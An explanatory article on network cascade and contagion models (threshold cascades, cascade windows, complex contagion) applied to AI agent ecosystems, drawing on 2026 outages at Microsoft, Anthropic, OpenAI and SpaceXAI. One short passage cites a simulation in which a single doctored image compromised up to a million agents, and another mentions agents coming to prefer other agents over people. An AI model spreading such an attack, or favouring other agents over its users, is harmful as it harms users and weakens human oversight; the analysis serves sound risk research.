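# Network models of cascades and systemic risk, applied to ecosystems of AI agents

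## What is a network cascade, and what links AI agents to one another?

A network cascade is a sequence in which the failure or change of some parts of a network causes others to fail or change. For example, a power line trips and its current overloads the lines beside it, or a bank defaults and leaves its lenders unable to pay their own debts. Physicists, economists and sociologists have built mathematical models of cascades, mostly to find out when a small fault brings down a large part of the system. Systemic risk, a term from finance, is the danger that a large part of a system fails together. More recently, researchers have asked whether the same models fit AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that take actions, such as calling tools or messaging other agents, with limited human direction.

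AI agents that never exchange a message can still fail together if they depend on the same service. On Thursday 12 November 2026, Microsoft's Exchange Online, which runs email and calendars for its business customers, began to break down. The trouble lasted more than 18 hours and reached businesses and governments in more than 70 countries, according to Freedom Bunker's *Back To The Fax Machine* (2026). Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot, lost access to mail and calendars. So did Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, which reach users' mailboxes through connectors to Microsoft 365. HeadTopics' *Microsoft 365 Outlook Teams Outage Impacts OpenAI Anthropic November 13 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI was investigating a problem with those connectors and that Anthropic traced its own problem to an upstream provider. Teams calls and chats, which do not need a mailbox, mostly kept working. An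 outage like this could stop an agent that sorts one firm's invoices and an agent that books another firm's meetings on the same afternoon.

### Nodes, links and three artificial networks

Network science describes a system like this as nodes connected by links. Here, each node is a mail service, a connector or an agent. In a map of dependencies, each link points from a provider to whatever depends on it, which is the direction in which a failure travels. One link runs from Exchange Online to the Claude connector, and others run from the connector to the agents that use it.

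A node's degree is its number of links. When links have a direction, it helps to count incoming links (the providers a node relies on) separately from outgoing links (the nodes that rely on it). The degree distribution *P(k)* is the share of nodes that have degree *k*. A hub, such as Exchange Online, is a node whose degree is far above average. Clustering is the share of pairs of a node's neighbours that are linked to each other, averaged over the nodes.

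Theorists rarely have a complete map of a real system, so they test their models on artificial networks with known properties. The Erdős–Rényi random graph has *n* nodes and links each pair with the same probability *p*. The average degree is *c = p(n − 1)*, and in a large network the degree distribution is close to the Poisson distribution, *P(k) = e^(−c) c^k / k!*. This probability falls very fast as *k* rises above the average, so hubs almost never occur.

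In a scale-free network, the degree distribution follows a power law, *P(k) ∝ k^(−γ)*, usually with *γ* between 2 and 3. Most nodes have few links, and a small number have a great many. Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert showed that one way to grow such a network is preferential attachment, in which nodes are added one at a time and each new node links to existing nodes with probability proportional to the number of links they already have. This gives *γ* = 3.

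The ring lattice has no randomness in it at all. Its nodes sit in a circle and each one has links to its nearest neighbours, half of them on either side. Anything that spreads has to crawl round the ring. For 10,000 nodes with ten links each on average, standard formulas give these approximate values:

| | Random graph | Scale-free network (preferential attachment) | Ring lattice |
|---|---|---|---|
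| Nodes with 30 or more links | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 31 | none |
| Clustering | 0.001 | under 0.01 | 0.67 |
| Average steps between two nodes | 4 | 4 | 500 |

No set of real AI agents exactly matches any of these artificial networks, which contain one kind of node and, in their basic form, links with no direction. An agent ecosystem has several kinds of node, and most of its links run one way.

### What an agent depends on

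Most agents run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model on which many products are built. An agent's builder usually rents the model from its developer, so many unrelated agents send their requests to the same service. On 3 September 2026, when Claude and Grok (the chatbot of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI) both had outages, the coding tool Cursor reported degraded service for its cloud agents, automations and review agents, according to Protos' *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage*. Cursor attributed the problems to the Grok and Claude faults, International Business Times reported in *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*.

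An agent also needs a host platform to start it, keep it running and store what it needs between steps. The host can fail while the model still works. According to the copy of OpenAI's notice in APIStatus.watch's *OpenAI outage* (2026), customers could not start new runs of OpenAI's Workspace Agents for 9 hours and 42 minutes on 11 and 12 November 2026.

To do anything beyond producing text, the agent calls tool servers, which supply data or carry out actions. Many of these calls follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. A tool server often relies on another service behind it, so dependencies are easy to overlook. In the Microsoft case, a connector could work correctly and still have no mail to return.

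Finally, agents depend on other agents. One agent may hand part of a job to another, or read a page or message that another wrote. Each agent can use another's output to produce its own, so chains of dependence can grow long and loop back on themselves. These links also carry faults that cause no outage. For example, an agent that receives a false figure from another agent keeps working and passes the figure on. Any map of these dependencies has to specify which failures travel along which links.

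### Three ways to fail together

Contagion spreads from node to node along links. For example, a bank defaults on a loan, the loss pushes its lender into default, and the lender's own creditors may then default too. Among AI agents, one agent writes a false claim into a shared document, a second repeats it in a summary, and a third acts on the summary. A central part of these models is each node's threshold, which is how much influence from its neighbours it takes to make it default or accept a false claim.

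In a common shock, one event hits many nodes at once because they share an exposure, and nothing passes between them. For example, many banks may hold the same mortgage bonds when the price of those bonds falls, or many agents may run on the same model when an update makes it misread a certain kind of invoice. The agents in the Microsoft outage also suffered a common shock, but the failure looks like contagion that stops after a link or two if the map includes Exchange Online as a node. If the map shows only agents and the messages between them, no path connects the agents that failed, and an analyst using that map would have judged them independent.

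Load shifting can make nodes fail one after another without any link between them, as long as they share a load. When a large bank stops lending overnight, its borrowers turn to the remaining lenders until those run short of cash. When a model provider goes down, software that switches automatically to a second provider can overload that one too. If 100 servers each run at 70% of capacity and 30 fail, the remaining 70 must run at full capacity to handle the same work. If one more fails, every server still running has more work than it can do.

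Something similar happened inside Exchange Online. A large number of servers failed automated health checks and dropped out, and their traffic moved to the machines still running. The overload hit parts of the process that sets up secure connections, according to Sakshi's *అదుపు తప్పిన ‘ఏఐ ఏజెంట్’ పనేనా ఇది?* (2026), an article in a Telugu daily. The article also considered the popular suspicion that a rogue AI agent was to blame and found no evidence for it. Servers that Microsoft brought back could freeze again as soon as traffic returned to them. Microsoft ruled out a rise in traffic as the cause but was still examining recent changes to its network configuration as a possible contributor, so it was not yet known why the first servers failed. An overload can also start without a failed server. In a ChatGPT outage of about 40 minutes, a faulty routing change sent far too much traffic to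 a small part of the available capacity, according to OpenAI.

The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for one kind of failure can do nothing for another or make it worse. Cutting links between agents limits contagion but does not protect against a common shock. In ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, commenting on the September outages, advised companies to use several models and prepare fallbacks. This is sensible advice for any single company, but if most companies choose the same fallback, their protection against a common shock causes load shifting.

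The three mechanisms can be hard to tell apart after the event. On 3 September, outages at Anthropic, SpaceXAI and OpenAI overlapped within a few hours. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to unnamed "compute partners". Anthropic had a deal to rent computing capacity from SpaceXAI, which makes a common shock plausible, but Anthropic mentioned only an infrastructure issue and did not say where it occurred. Some users suggested load shifting, in which people moved to ChatGPT because Claude and Grok were down. The timing fits, since OpenAI's trouble started about an hour later. However, OpenAI attributed its outage to a routing error that began at about 7:43 a.m. Pacific time and that it fixed about half an hour later. Xinhua's *Major U.S.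 AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) found no public confirmation of a common cause. Cursor's outage is the clearest case that day of one company's failure bringing down another's service, but only because Cursor named its providers.

A fourth possibility is coincidence. In mid-November 2026, Americans lost access to bank accounts, flights and email in quick succession, and Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, judged that the outages were probably unconnected. Outages of AI services have also become common enough to overlap by chance. Ookla, which runs the outage tracker Downdetector, counted 6 high-disruption days across four major AI apps in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*. A day counts when user reports exceed ten times the service's own median. If that median covers the whole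 period, growth in the number of users would make later days more likely to qualify. But even with well under 51 such days, unrelated outages could overlap and look like a cascade.

### How the idea reached AI agents

Several 2025 works apply network ideas to AI, in varying detail. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, start from the finding that damage to a few nodes in one network can spread to another, as when a power cut takes down the internet and the loss of the internet causes further power cuts. They argue that foundation models carry a similar risk, because a minor defect in one can propagate to every setting where it is deployed. Their argument is conceptual, and one of their examples is that a model which produces insecure code also tends to give malicious advice in unrelated contexts. This is good evidence that failures correlate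 across one model's deployments, but not that failures spread from one deployment to another. Most of what they call cascading is a common shock, in the terms above.

Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, work through two invented scenarios, a smart electricity grid and a welfare system. In the grid, for example, trading agents that behave like a herd make the energy market volatile. Such scenarios can show how a harm might come about, but not how likely it is. The study names a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which covers networks at greater length, as its closest predecessor.

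Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) list network effects as one of seven risk factors in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They expect networks to change as AI takes over positions that people used to hold. Software is easy to copy, so there may be many more nodes. Agents act quickly, so interactions speed up, and general-purpose agents can connect to almost anything, so links become denser. These are reasonable inferences from what software is like, but the section on networks includes no measurements of a deployed agent network to test them against.

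Its one original experiment tests how errors build up as agents pass information along. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or in a humorous tone, and tried to answer the questions from each new version. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, a loss of roughly 6% of the remaining correct answers per rewrite if the rate was constant. The effect is large, but the experiment used a single chain in which no agent could check the original, and the models were already old when the report appeared. A humorous rewrite may also drop a detail, which the test would count the same as a falsehood, although a missing fact does much less to mislead the next reader.

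In simulation, a deliberate attack can spread among AI agents by contagion in the strict sense. In a 2024 study by Gu and colleagues, one doctored image compromised a network of up to a million agents, in a number of steps that grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. Growth by doubling has this property, since twenty doublings are enough to pass a million.

Hammond and colleagues also worry that the links will change. Agents may start to prefer other agents to people as partners because they are faster, cheaper or more compatible, and preferential attachment could then make AI systems more central to the network than anyone intended. A developer's update might also connect or disconnect a vast number of agents at once. The evidence they cite is studies of AI systems' preferences and an anecdote about forum bots that ended up talking among themselves.

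Of the claims Hammond and colleagues make, the one about foundation models has the most obvious parallel in the outages of 2026. They argue that training a leading model costs so much that only a few companies can do it, so many agents will probably run on a small number of similar models. In network terms, they describe this as a highly uneven degree distribution, with the models as critical nodes. The agents built on them would share failure modes, security holes and biases. They make the prediction conditional on current trends, and they concede in a footnote that new developers had just produced strong models at lower cost. They base their argument on the economics of training and do not count how many agents run on each model, which would show how uneven the distribution is.

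## When can one small trigger set off a very large cascade?

Whether a contagion spreads or stops depends on the thresholds of the nodes it reaches, and a tiny difference in those thresholds can change the outcome completely. In the standard example, from the sociology paper *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

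If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the window still breaks, but nobody will join a lone rioter, so the riot ends with one participant. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51. A group's average disposition therefore doesn't determine what the group does, and inferring people's dispositions from the group's behavior is just as risky. Granovetter remarks that a newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

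Let *F(x)* be the share of the crowd whose threshold is at most *x*. If a share *r* is rioting now, the share rioting at the next step is *F(r)*, and the riot stops growing when *F(r) = r*. Granovetter applied this rule to 100 people whose thresholds are normally distributed with a mean of 25. As the standard deviation rises from zero to about 12.2, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about six. Just past that point, it jumps to nearly 100. The curve *F(r)* at first crosses the diagonal *F(r) = r* three times, and the riot stops at the lowest crossing. At about 12.2, the two lower crossings merge and then vanish, so the riot grows until it reaches the remaining crossing near 100.

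Chance can have the same effect. Suppose a city's population has evenly distributed thresholds from 0% to 99%, and each crowd is a random sample of 100 people. About 37% of crowds will contain nobody with a threshold of 0%, so nobody riots. Another 14% will contain exactly one such person and nobody with a threshold of 1%, so only that one person riots. In about half of all crowds, at most one person riots, although everyone would riot in a crowd that exactly matched the population.

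In this basic model everyone sees everyone else, but who can see whom affects the size of a cascade. Granovetter also ran simulations in which people gave extra weight to their friends' behaviour. In the crowd with thresholds 0 to 99, the most common result in most of those simulations was a single rioter instead of 100.

### Vulnerable nodes

In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, Watts (2002) gave each node its own limited set of neighbours. All nodes start inactive except a small seed, often a single node. An inactive node becomes active when at least a fraction *φ* of its neighbours are active, and then stays active. Watts asked how far activation spreads from the seed.

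Because the threshold is a fraction, nodes with few links change most easily. If *φ* = 0.18, one active neighbour is enough to activate a node with five neighbours (20%) but not a node with six (under 17%). In general, one active neighbour is enough if the node's degree *k* is at most 1/*φ*. Watts calls such nodes vulnerable and all others stable.

In a very large random graph with few links per node, short loops are rare, so hardly any node near a single seed has two active neighbours. The cascade can therefore advance only through vulnerable nodes. If these form small clusters surrounded by stable nodes, the cascade fills one cluster and stops. A large cascade needs a giant component of vulnerable nodes, meaning a connected cluster that holds a fixed share of the network however large the network grows. Whether a large cascade is possible thus becomes a question about percolation, the study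 of when networks have such components.

The condition for a giant vulnerable cluster follows from counting links. Take a link that leads away from an active node and look at the node on its far end. Nodes with many links sit at the end of many links, so this node has degree *k* with probability *kP(k)/c*, where *c* is the average degree. Let *v(k)* be the share of nodes of degree *k* that are vulnerable. If the node is vulnerable, it becomes active and has *k* − 1 other links along which to pass the change on. Averaging over all degrees gives the branching ratio, the average number of further nodes that each newly active node activates early in the cascade:

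*R = (1/c) Σ k(k − 1) v(k) P(k)*

If *R* is below 1, each round of the cascade is smaller on average than the one before, and it dies out. Large cascades are possible when *R* exceeds 1, or equivalently when

*Σ k(k − 1) v(k) P(k) > c*

Watts derived this cascade condition differently, by finding when the average size of a vulnerable cluster becomes infinite. As *k* rises, *k(k − 1)* grows but *v(k)* shrinks, because nodes with more links are harder to activate. The condition therefore usually holds either between two values of the average degree or not at all.

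### The cascade window

On an Erdős–Rényi random graph where every node has *φ* = 0.18, nodes with up to five links are vulnerable. The branching ratio is then *R = c e^(−c) (1 + c + c²/2 + c³/6)*, which gives these values:

| Average degree | Vulnerable nodes | Branching ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.98 |
| 2 | 98% | 1.71 |
| 3 | 92% | 1.94 |
| 4 | 79% | 1.73 |
| 5 | 62% | 1.33 |
| 6 | 45% | 0.91 |

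The ratio exceeds 1 when the average degree is between about 1.0 and 5.8. Below this window, nearly every node is vulnerable, but the network consists of small separate pieces. Above it, almost half the nodes can still be vulnerable, but they have few links and mostly border stable nodes. Watts simulated networks of 10,000 nodes with one seed each and found boundaries close to the predicted ones, but not identical.

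Cascades behave very differently at the two edges. Near the lower edge, the network's connectivity limits how far they spread. Cascade sizes there follow a power law, with many small cascades and a few large ones. Even the large ones are modest, because at an average degree of 1.05 the network's giant component holds only about 9% of the nodes.

Near the upper edge, the network is well connected, and the stability of its nodes limits cascades. Most seeds have only stable neighbours, so most cascades end at once. Rarely, a seed touches the giant vulnerable cluster, and the whole cluster becomes active. Stable nodes then have two or three active neighbours instead of one, which is enough to activate many of them, and these activate others in turn. Watts offered this as a plausible explanation, not a proof, for his finding that large cascades reached nearly the entire connected network, however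 small the vulnerable cluster was.

Watts's equations imply that a random seed sets off a large cascade about 38% of the time at an average degree of 5.5, 11% at 5.7 and 1% at 5.76. At each of these degrees, a large cascade reaches more than 99% of nodes. In one set of 1,000 simulated shocks near the upper edge, Watts saw a single large cascade, which covered the whole network. Judged by the other 999 shocks, the network would have looked very safe. He calls this pattern robust yet fragile, because a system can withstand most shocks and then fail badly under one that looks no different beforehand. Real systems might resemble either edge, and Watts wrote that there was too little data on cascade sizes to say which. The model therefore shows how rare, enormous failures could arise, but not that any particular failure arose this way.

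The cascade window widens if thresholds differ from node to node, because some well-connected nodes will have low thresholds and can pass a change to many others. If degrees vary more, as in a scale-free network, the window narrows for random seeds, since nodes that are vulnerable only because they have few links can pass a change to only a few others. A hub is a more dangerous seed than an average node because more of its links may lead into the vulnerable cluster. In a random graph, this difference is large near the lower edge of the window and slight near the upper edge.

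### How the size of the seed changes the answer

Watts's condition assumes that the seed is vanishingly small compared with the network. His simulations suggested that a seed a thousandth of the network's size was small enough for this assumption. Gleeson and Cahalane (2007), in *Seed size strongly affects cascades on random networks*, analyzed cascades in which a fixed share *s* of nodes starts out active, and found that the condition for large cascades is very sensitive to *s*.

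Their method treats the random graph as a tree, in which activation travels upwards from the branches towards the top. Let *q* be the probability that a node reached by following a link down the tree is active, given that the node above it is not yet active. Either the node was in the seed, or enough of its *k* − 1 neighbours further down have become active. So *q* must satisfy

*q = s + (1 − s) Σₖ [kP(k)/c] Σₘ B(m; k − 1, q) F(m/k)*

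Here *B(m; k − 1, q)* is the binomial probability that exactly *m* of those *k* − 1 neighbours are active, and *F(m/k)* is the probability that a node's threshold is at most *m/k*. The unknown *q* appears on both sides, which makes this a self-consistency equation. University of Vermont's *Complex Networks, CSYS/MATH 303* (2010), a course sheet, sets it out as a rule to apply repeatedly. Start with *q = s*, compute the right-hand side, put the result back in, and continue until *q* stops changing. The final share of active nodes, *A*, then comes from the same sum taken over all *k* neighbours of an ordinary node:

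*A = s + (1 − s) Σₖ P(k) Σₘ B(m; k, q) F(m/k)*

This is Granovetter's rule adapted to a network. In both cases the process stops at the lowest point where the two sides of the equation are equal, and a small change can make that point disappear.

A seed can tip a network outside Watts's window because some stable nodes will have two active neighbours by chance. With an average degree of 7 and *φ* = 0.18 again, the branching ratio is 0.57, so a cascade from one node in an enormous network will die out. But a node with seven links needs only two active neighbours to activate. If 1% of nodes are active at random, about 1 in 490 such nodes has at least two active neighbours. If 2% are active, about 1 in 127 does, so doubling the active share roughly quadruples the number of stable nodes that activate. Watts's condition omits this effect, which is correct for a vanishingly small seed. With a larger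 seed, the effect can more than make up for the low branching ratio.

In numerical solutions of the equation, a random seed of about 0.02% of nodes tips nearly the whole network at an average degree of 6, just outside the window. The seed needed is about 0.3% at an average degree of 7 and about 0.6% at 8. In a network of 10,000 nodes, these seeds would be about 2, 30 and 65 nodes. A seed of 0.1%, which Watts uses as a rule of thumb for negligible, moves the upper edge of the window from about 5.8 to about 6.4. A network whose average degree looks safe against one failure can therefore be unsafe against a few dozen simultaneous failures, such as a common shock would produce.

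A single seed can sometimes have this effect too if the network is small. *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) reports large cascades in simulations well outside the predicted window. It proposes that two active nodes in one vulnerable cluster can activate a stable neighbour they share, which then spreads the cascade to a neighbour in another vulnerable cluster with no direct link to the first. Such shared neighbours are too rare to matter in an infinite random graph, but they may matter in real networks, which are finite.

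*Heuristic Strategies for Persuader Selection in Contagions on Complex Networks* reports that large cascades occur at any threshold if enough nodes are active at the start. At high thresholds, that number may be too large to count as a small trigger.

Gleeson and Cahalane also found that the lower edge can be abrupt. In Watts's version, the size of large cascades grows smoothly from zero as the average degree passes 1, so an operator who kept adding links might see cascades gradually get bigger. Gleeson and Cahalane used normally distributed thresholds with a standard deviation of 0.2. Some thresholds are then negative, and nodes with negative thresholds activate without any influence from neighbours and so seed the cascade. When the average threshold is above about 0.354, adding links makes the final active share jump from near zero to near one, so the operator would not see medium-sized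 cascades first as a warning.

### What the model leaves out

In Watts's model, the links never change, active nodes never switch back, and chance alone determines which nodes are linked. These assumptions make the mathematics easier, but none is obviously true of people, banks or software. Researchers who let links change during a cascade, as in *Threshold Cascade Dynamics in Coevolving Networks*, compare their results with the cascade window on a fixed random graph.

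*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) makes two changes to Granovetter's model of a crowd in which everyone sees everyone. Participants can drop out again, and their decisions include some randomness, so someone whose threshold has been met will usually but not always join. The average error rate was about 3%. Macy and Evtushenko drew 100 crowds of 100 people with bell-curve thresholds at Granovetter's tipping point. Under the original rules, about a quarter of the crowds reached nearly full participation and the rest failed. With noise and withdrawal, all of them reached full participation within about 25 steps.

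Noise in individual decisions made the collective outcome easier to predict. With noise, a crowd that lacks a person with threshold 1 no longer stalls, because sooner or later someone joins by mistake and raises the number of participants to the next person's threshold. The effect was strong in crowds of 1,000 and weak in crowds of 10, which have fewer chances for such a mistake. Noise could also start cascades in groups with too few instigators to begin one.

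These results suggest that withdrawal alone does not protect a group, but they do not isolate its effect, because Macy and Evtushenko always paired it with noise. Their participants also leave only by error or because too few others are still taking part. An AI agent could also leave because an engineer repairs it or because it checks a claim and finds it false, and such withdrawals could stop a cascade that noise alone would not.

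The assumption of random wiring fails in several ways. For example, real networks can be clustered, and clustering can either help or hinder a cascade. *Cascades on a class of clustered random networks* (Hackett, Melnik and Gleeson, 2010) derives a criterion for predicting which will happen. *Percolation on complex networks* (2021), a review, reports that in threshold models clustering makes cascades smaller when the average degree is low or high, and larger when it is in between.

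Many networks also have modules, which are groups with many links inside them and few between them. *Degree-targeted cascades in modular, degree-heterogeneous networks* (2020) finds that a cascade can start from fewer seeds if they are hubs. But it spreads from one module to another only if the links between them reach a critical level, and that level is the same whichever nodes are the seeds. If this holds outside the model, limiting the links between groups would be a more dependable safeguard than protecting the likeliest seeds, because it doesn't require knowing where a cascade will start.

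When links have a direction, the location of the seed can matter even more. *Cascades on Networks with Functional Structure* (2025) examines networks with several giant parts, in each of which every node can reach every other by following the direction of the links. In one simulated network of a million nodes, about 10% of single seeds led to a large cascade and about another 10% led to one of intermediate size. The standard analysis, which starts with a small share of nodes active across the whole network, gave only the larger size.

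The standard analysis's prediction can also be wrong for every single seed. Suppose a network has three such parts, with links running from the left and right parts to the middle. A seed on the left or right can activate its own part and the middle, while a seed in the middle can activate only the middle. The standard analysis predicts that all three parts become active, but no single seed can activate more than two. Because most links in an agent ecosystem run one way, the standard formula could overstate the damage from any one failure there, even if it is right about many failures at once.

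## What changes when one exposure is not enough?

In Watts's model, a cascade from a single seed in a very large network starts with nodes that one active neighbour can activate. Many things need more than one exposure to spread. A company may wait to see several competitors use a new technology before buying it, and a developer might set up an AI agent to accept a claim only when two other agents confirm it. Spread is called simple contagion if one exposure can be enough, and complex contagion if a node needs reinforcement from several neighbours. A link that speeds up one kind may not help the other.

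### Two rules for spread

The standard model of simple contagion is the independent-cascade model. When a node becomes active, it gets one chance to activate each inactive neighbour and succeeds with probability *q*, whatever happens on other links. Each additional active neighbour therefore only adds another chance, and a node with *m* neighbours that become active will itself become active with probability *1 − (1 − q)^m*. With *q* = 0.2, this is 20% for one neighbour, 36% for two and 49% for three.

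On an Erdős–Rényi random graph with average degree *c*, the branching ratio is *qc*, so with *q* = 0.2 large cascades become possible once *c* exceeds 5. Unlike Watts's cascade window, this range has no upper limit. Inactive neighbours do not make a node less likely to activate, so adding links can only help the contagion spread.

In the basic model of complex contagion, a node becomes active when at least *a* of its neighbours are active, where *a* is two or more. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, count distinct sources rather than exposures. Someone who meets an infected colleague ten times has ten chances to catch a cold, but someone who hears a rumour ten times from one colleague has only one source. Centola and Macy suggest several reasons why people want more than one. For example, a surprising story is more credible when different people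 tell it, and some innovations are more valuable when others already use them.

### A ring worked by hand

Suppose 16 nodes, numbered 1 to 16, form a ring lattice in which each node links to the two nearest nodes on each side, so node 5 links to nodes 3, 4, 6 and 7. Nodes 1 and 2 start active, and all nodes update together at each step. In the simple contagion, *q* = 1, so one active neighbour is always enough to activate a node, while in the complex contagion a node needs two.

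The complex contagion reaches node 3 at the first step, because node 3 links to both 1 and 2. Node 4 links to 2 but not to 1, so the contagion reaches it only after node 3. The complex contagion advances by one node per step in each direction and fills the ring in seven steps. The simple contagion advances by two nodes per step in each direction and takes four.

A long link from node 1 to node 9, on the far side of the ring, lets the simple contagion reach node 9 at once, spread from there as well, and finish in three steps. On a very large ring, a link to the opposite side would roughly halve its time. The link to node 9 does not speed up the complex contagion, which still takes seven steps to fill the ring, because node 9 has only one active neighbour and needs two.

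A second long link, from node 2 to node 9, would activate node 9, but nodes 8 and 10 would then have only one active neighbour each. A third link, from node 2 to node 10, solves this. Node 10 now has two active neighbours, 2 and 9, and together nodes 9 and 10 can start a new cascade just as nodes 1 and 2 did. Removing links from the original ring has the opposite pattern of effects:

| Change to the original ring | Simple contagion | Complex contagion |
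|---|---|---|
| None | 4 steps | 7 steps |
| Add 1–9 | 3 steps | 7 steps |
| Add 1–9, 2–9 and 2–10 | 2 steps | 4 steps |
| Remove 6–8 | 4 steps | 8 steps |
| Remove 6–8 and 11–13 | 4 steps | stops at 12 nodes |

Without the link 6–8, node 8 has only one active neighbour when the cascade arrives from that side, so it stays inactive until the cascade reaches it from the other side. If the link 11–13 is also missing, the cascade stops on both sides, and nodes 8 to 11 never become active.

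### Wide bridges

Centola and Macy define a bridge as a set of links that joins two neighbourhoods, and its width as the number of those links. On a ring, a contagion with threshold *a* needs a bridge of width *a(a + 1)/2*. That is one link for a simple contagion, three for a threshold of two and six for a threshold of three. A few random long links almost never form a wide bridge, because they would all have to join the same two neighbourhoods. Wide bridges mostly come from clustering, but they can still cover large geographical distances. *Complex contagions* (2022) gives the example of groups of peers on social media.

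If each node on a ring has *z* links, the widest bridge between neighbouring parts of the ring has *z(z + 2)/8* links. With *z* = 4 this is three, the number a threshold of two requires, so none are spare. With *z* = 10 it is 15, so 12 of them, or 80%, are spare. (Centola and Macy print 75%, but their formula gives 80%.) Replacing some of these spare links with random long ones can speed up even a complex contagion. If too many are replaced, the contagion can no longer spread locally.

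Centola and Macy found the same pattern in simulations on a grid of 40,000 nodes with eight neighbours each. They replaced a growing share of the links with random ones. For a simple contagion, more random links always meant faster spread. At a threshold of two, a moderate number of random links helped the contagion spread, but it stopped spreading once they passed about 10% of all links. At a threshold of three, the limit was about 3%. Every simulated cascade reached either at least 99% of nodes or fewer than 1%.

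Hubs did not help the complex contagion. In a clustered scale-free network with a threshold of two, the limit fell to about 0.1%. Most nodes there have few links, so the bridges between them contain few spare links. An active hub also counts as only one source for each neighbour, however many neighbours it has.

### An experiment with people

Centola and Macy knew of no study that had directly tested whether complex contagions need wide bridges. Centola came closer in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (2010) by building the networks himself. He recruited 1,528 people from health websites and gave each a fixed set of six or eight anonymous "health buddies". In each of six trials, he randomly assigned people to either a clustered network or a random network. The two networks had the same number of people, between 98 and 144, and the same number of buddies per person.

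The behaviour was registering for a health forum that nobody outside the experiment could see. In each network, one randomly chosen seed sent the first messages, and whenever someone registered, their buddies received an email inviting them to do the same. After three weeks, an average of 53.8% of people in the clustered networks had registered, compared with 38.3% in the random ones. Registration also spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks.

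People were significantly more likely to register after a second invitation than after one, and a third added a smaller increase. Fewer than 15% of people who registered after one invitation returned to the forum, compared with over 30% after two and 40% after three. Centola randomly assigned the networks but not the number of invitations, so people who registered only after a third invitation may have differed in other ways from those who registered after the first. The comparison between networks is therefore the stronger evidence.

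The experiment shows that clustering can help a behaviour spread, but it doesn't show that people had a threshold of two. With one seed per network, a strict threshold of two would have prevented anyone else from registering. Some people must have registered after one invitation, and enough did for the behaviour to reach over a third of the people in the random networks. Registering was easy, and Centola expected harder behaviours, such as dieting, to depend even more on clustering, but he did not test this.

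### The case for long links

Whether one source is occasionally enough matters a great deal. Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018), in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, argue that strict thresholds are unrealistic, because studies find that people often adopt a behaviour when only one neighbour has adopted it. They gave nodes a threshold of two but let a node with one active neighbour become active with a small probability *q* at each step.

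They started from a ring of *n* nodes with four links each, on which a strict complex contagion takes about *n*/2 steps. Then they kept each node's links to its two nearest neighbours and replaced the rest with random long links. With a strict threshold, this rewiring would nearly always stop the contagion. With a small *q*, the active stretch of the ring grows slowly, one node at a time. Once it contains about √*n* nodes, two of its long links probably lead to the same distant node, for the same reason that two people in a fairly small group probably share a birthday. That node then has two active neighbours and starts a new stretch.

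The whole process takes on the order of √*n*/*q* steps, ignoring slowly growing factors. Making the ring four times as large doubles this time but quadruples the time on the original ring. On a large ring, the long links therefore speed up the contagion as long as *q* is well above 1/√*n*, which is 1 in 1,000 for a ring of a million nodes. But replacing far fewer than √*n* links slows the contagion when one-source adoption can happen only between nearest neighbours on the ring.

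Eckles and colleagues also simulated contagions on real social networks, including 175 Chinese villages and 40 American college networks on Facebook. Nodes with two active neighbours always became active, and those with one had a 5% chance of becoming active at each step. In all five sets of networks, replacing 10% of the links with random ones shortened the average time to reach 90% of people. In all five, that time was also shorter after adding 10% more links at random than after adding 10% more between people with neighbours in common.

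These tests simulated behaviour on real networks. In the main version, active nodes stayed influential forever, so anyone with an active neighbour would eventually become active and only the speed could differ. Eckles and colleagues tested another version in which active nodes could stop influencing others, and random links still helped. Centola and Macy had also tried noisy thresholds and found the opposite. In their version, active nodes could switch off again. This may explain part of the difference, because an isolated adopter at the end of a long link has no active neighbours nearby to keep it active.

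### Reach against reinforcement

*Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (Wan, Riedl and Lazer, 2024) puts both results into one model. An exposure succeeds with probability *p₁* until a node has been exposed to *i* different active neighbours, and with probability *p₂* from then on. Active nodes influence others for *T* steps. The model reduces to the independent-cascade model when *p₁* = *p₂* and *T* = 1, and to a strict threshold when *p₁* = 0 and *p₂* = 1. Random links extend a contagion's reach because they lead to new nodes, while clustered links reinforce it because several of them lead to the same node.

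A contagion can spread through a random network without reinforcement once its branching ratio exceeds 1. In a network where every node has *k* links, this happens when *p₁* exceeds

*p₁\* = 1 − (1 − 1/(k − 1))^(1/T)*

With ten links per node, *p₁\** is about 11% if active nodes influence others for one step, and about 2.3% if they do so for five steps. Above *p₁\**, the contagion spreads at least as far on a random network as on a clustered one in most cases, and faster.

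Wan and colleagues simulated combinations of *p₁* and *p₂* with *p₂* at least as large as *p₁*. Even in the settings that favoured clustering most, clustered networks reached at least five percentage points more of the population in only 22% of the combinations. This share counts every combination equally, but real behaviours may well be concentrated in one part of the range. A more useful finding for judging a particular case is that clustering never gave a five-point lead unless *p₂* was at least 1.9 times *p₁*. They report that studies of human peer influence rarely find ratios above two.

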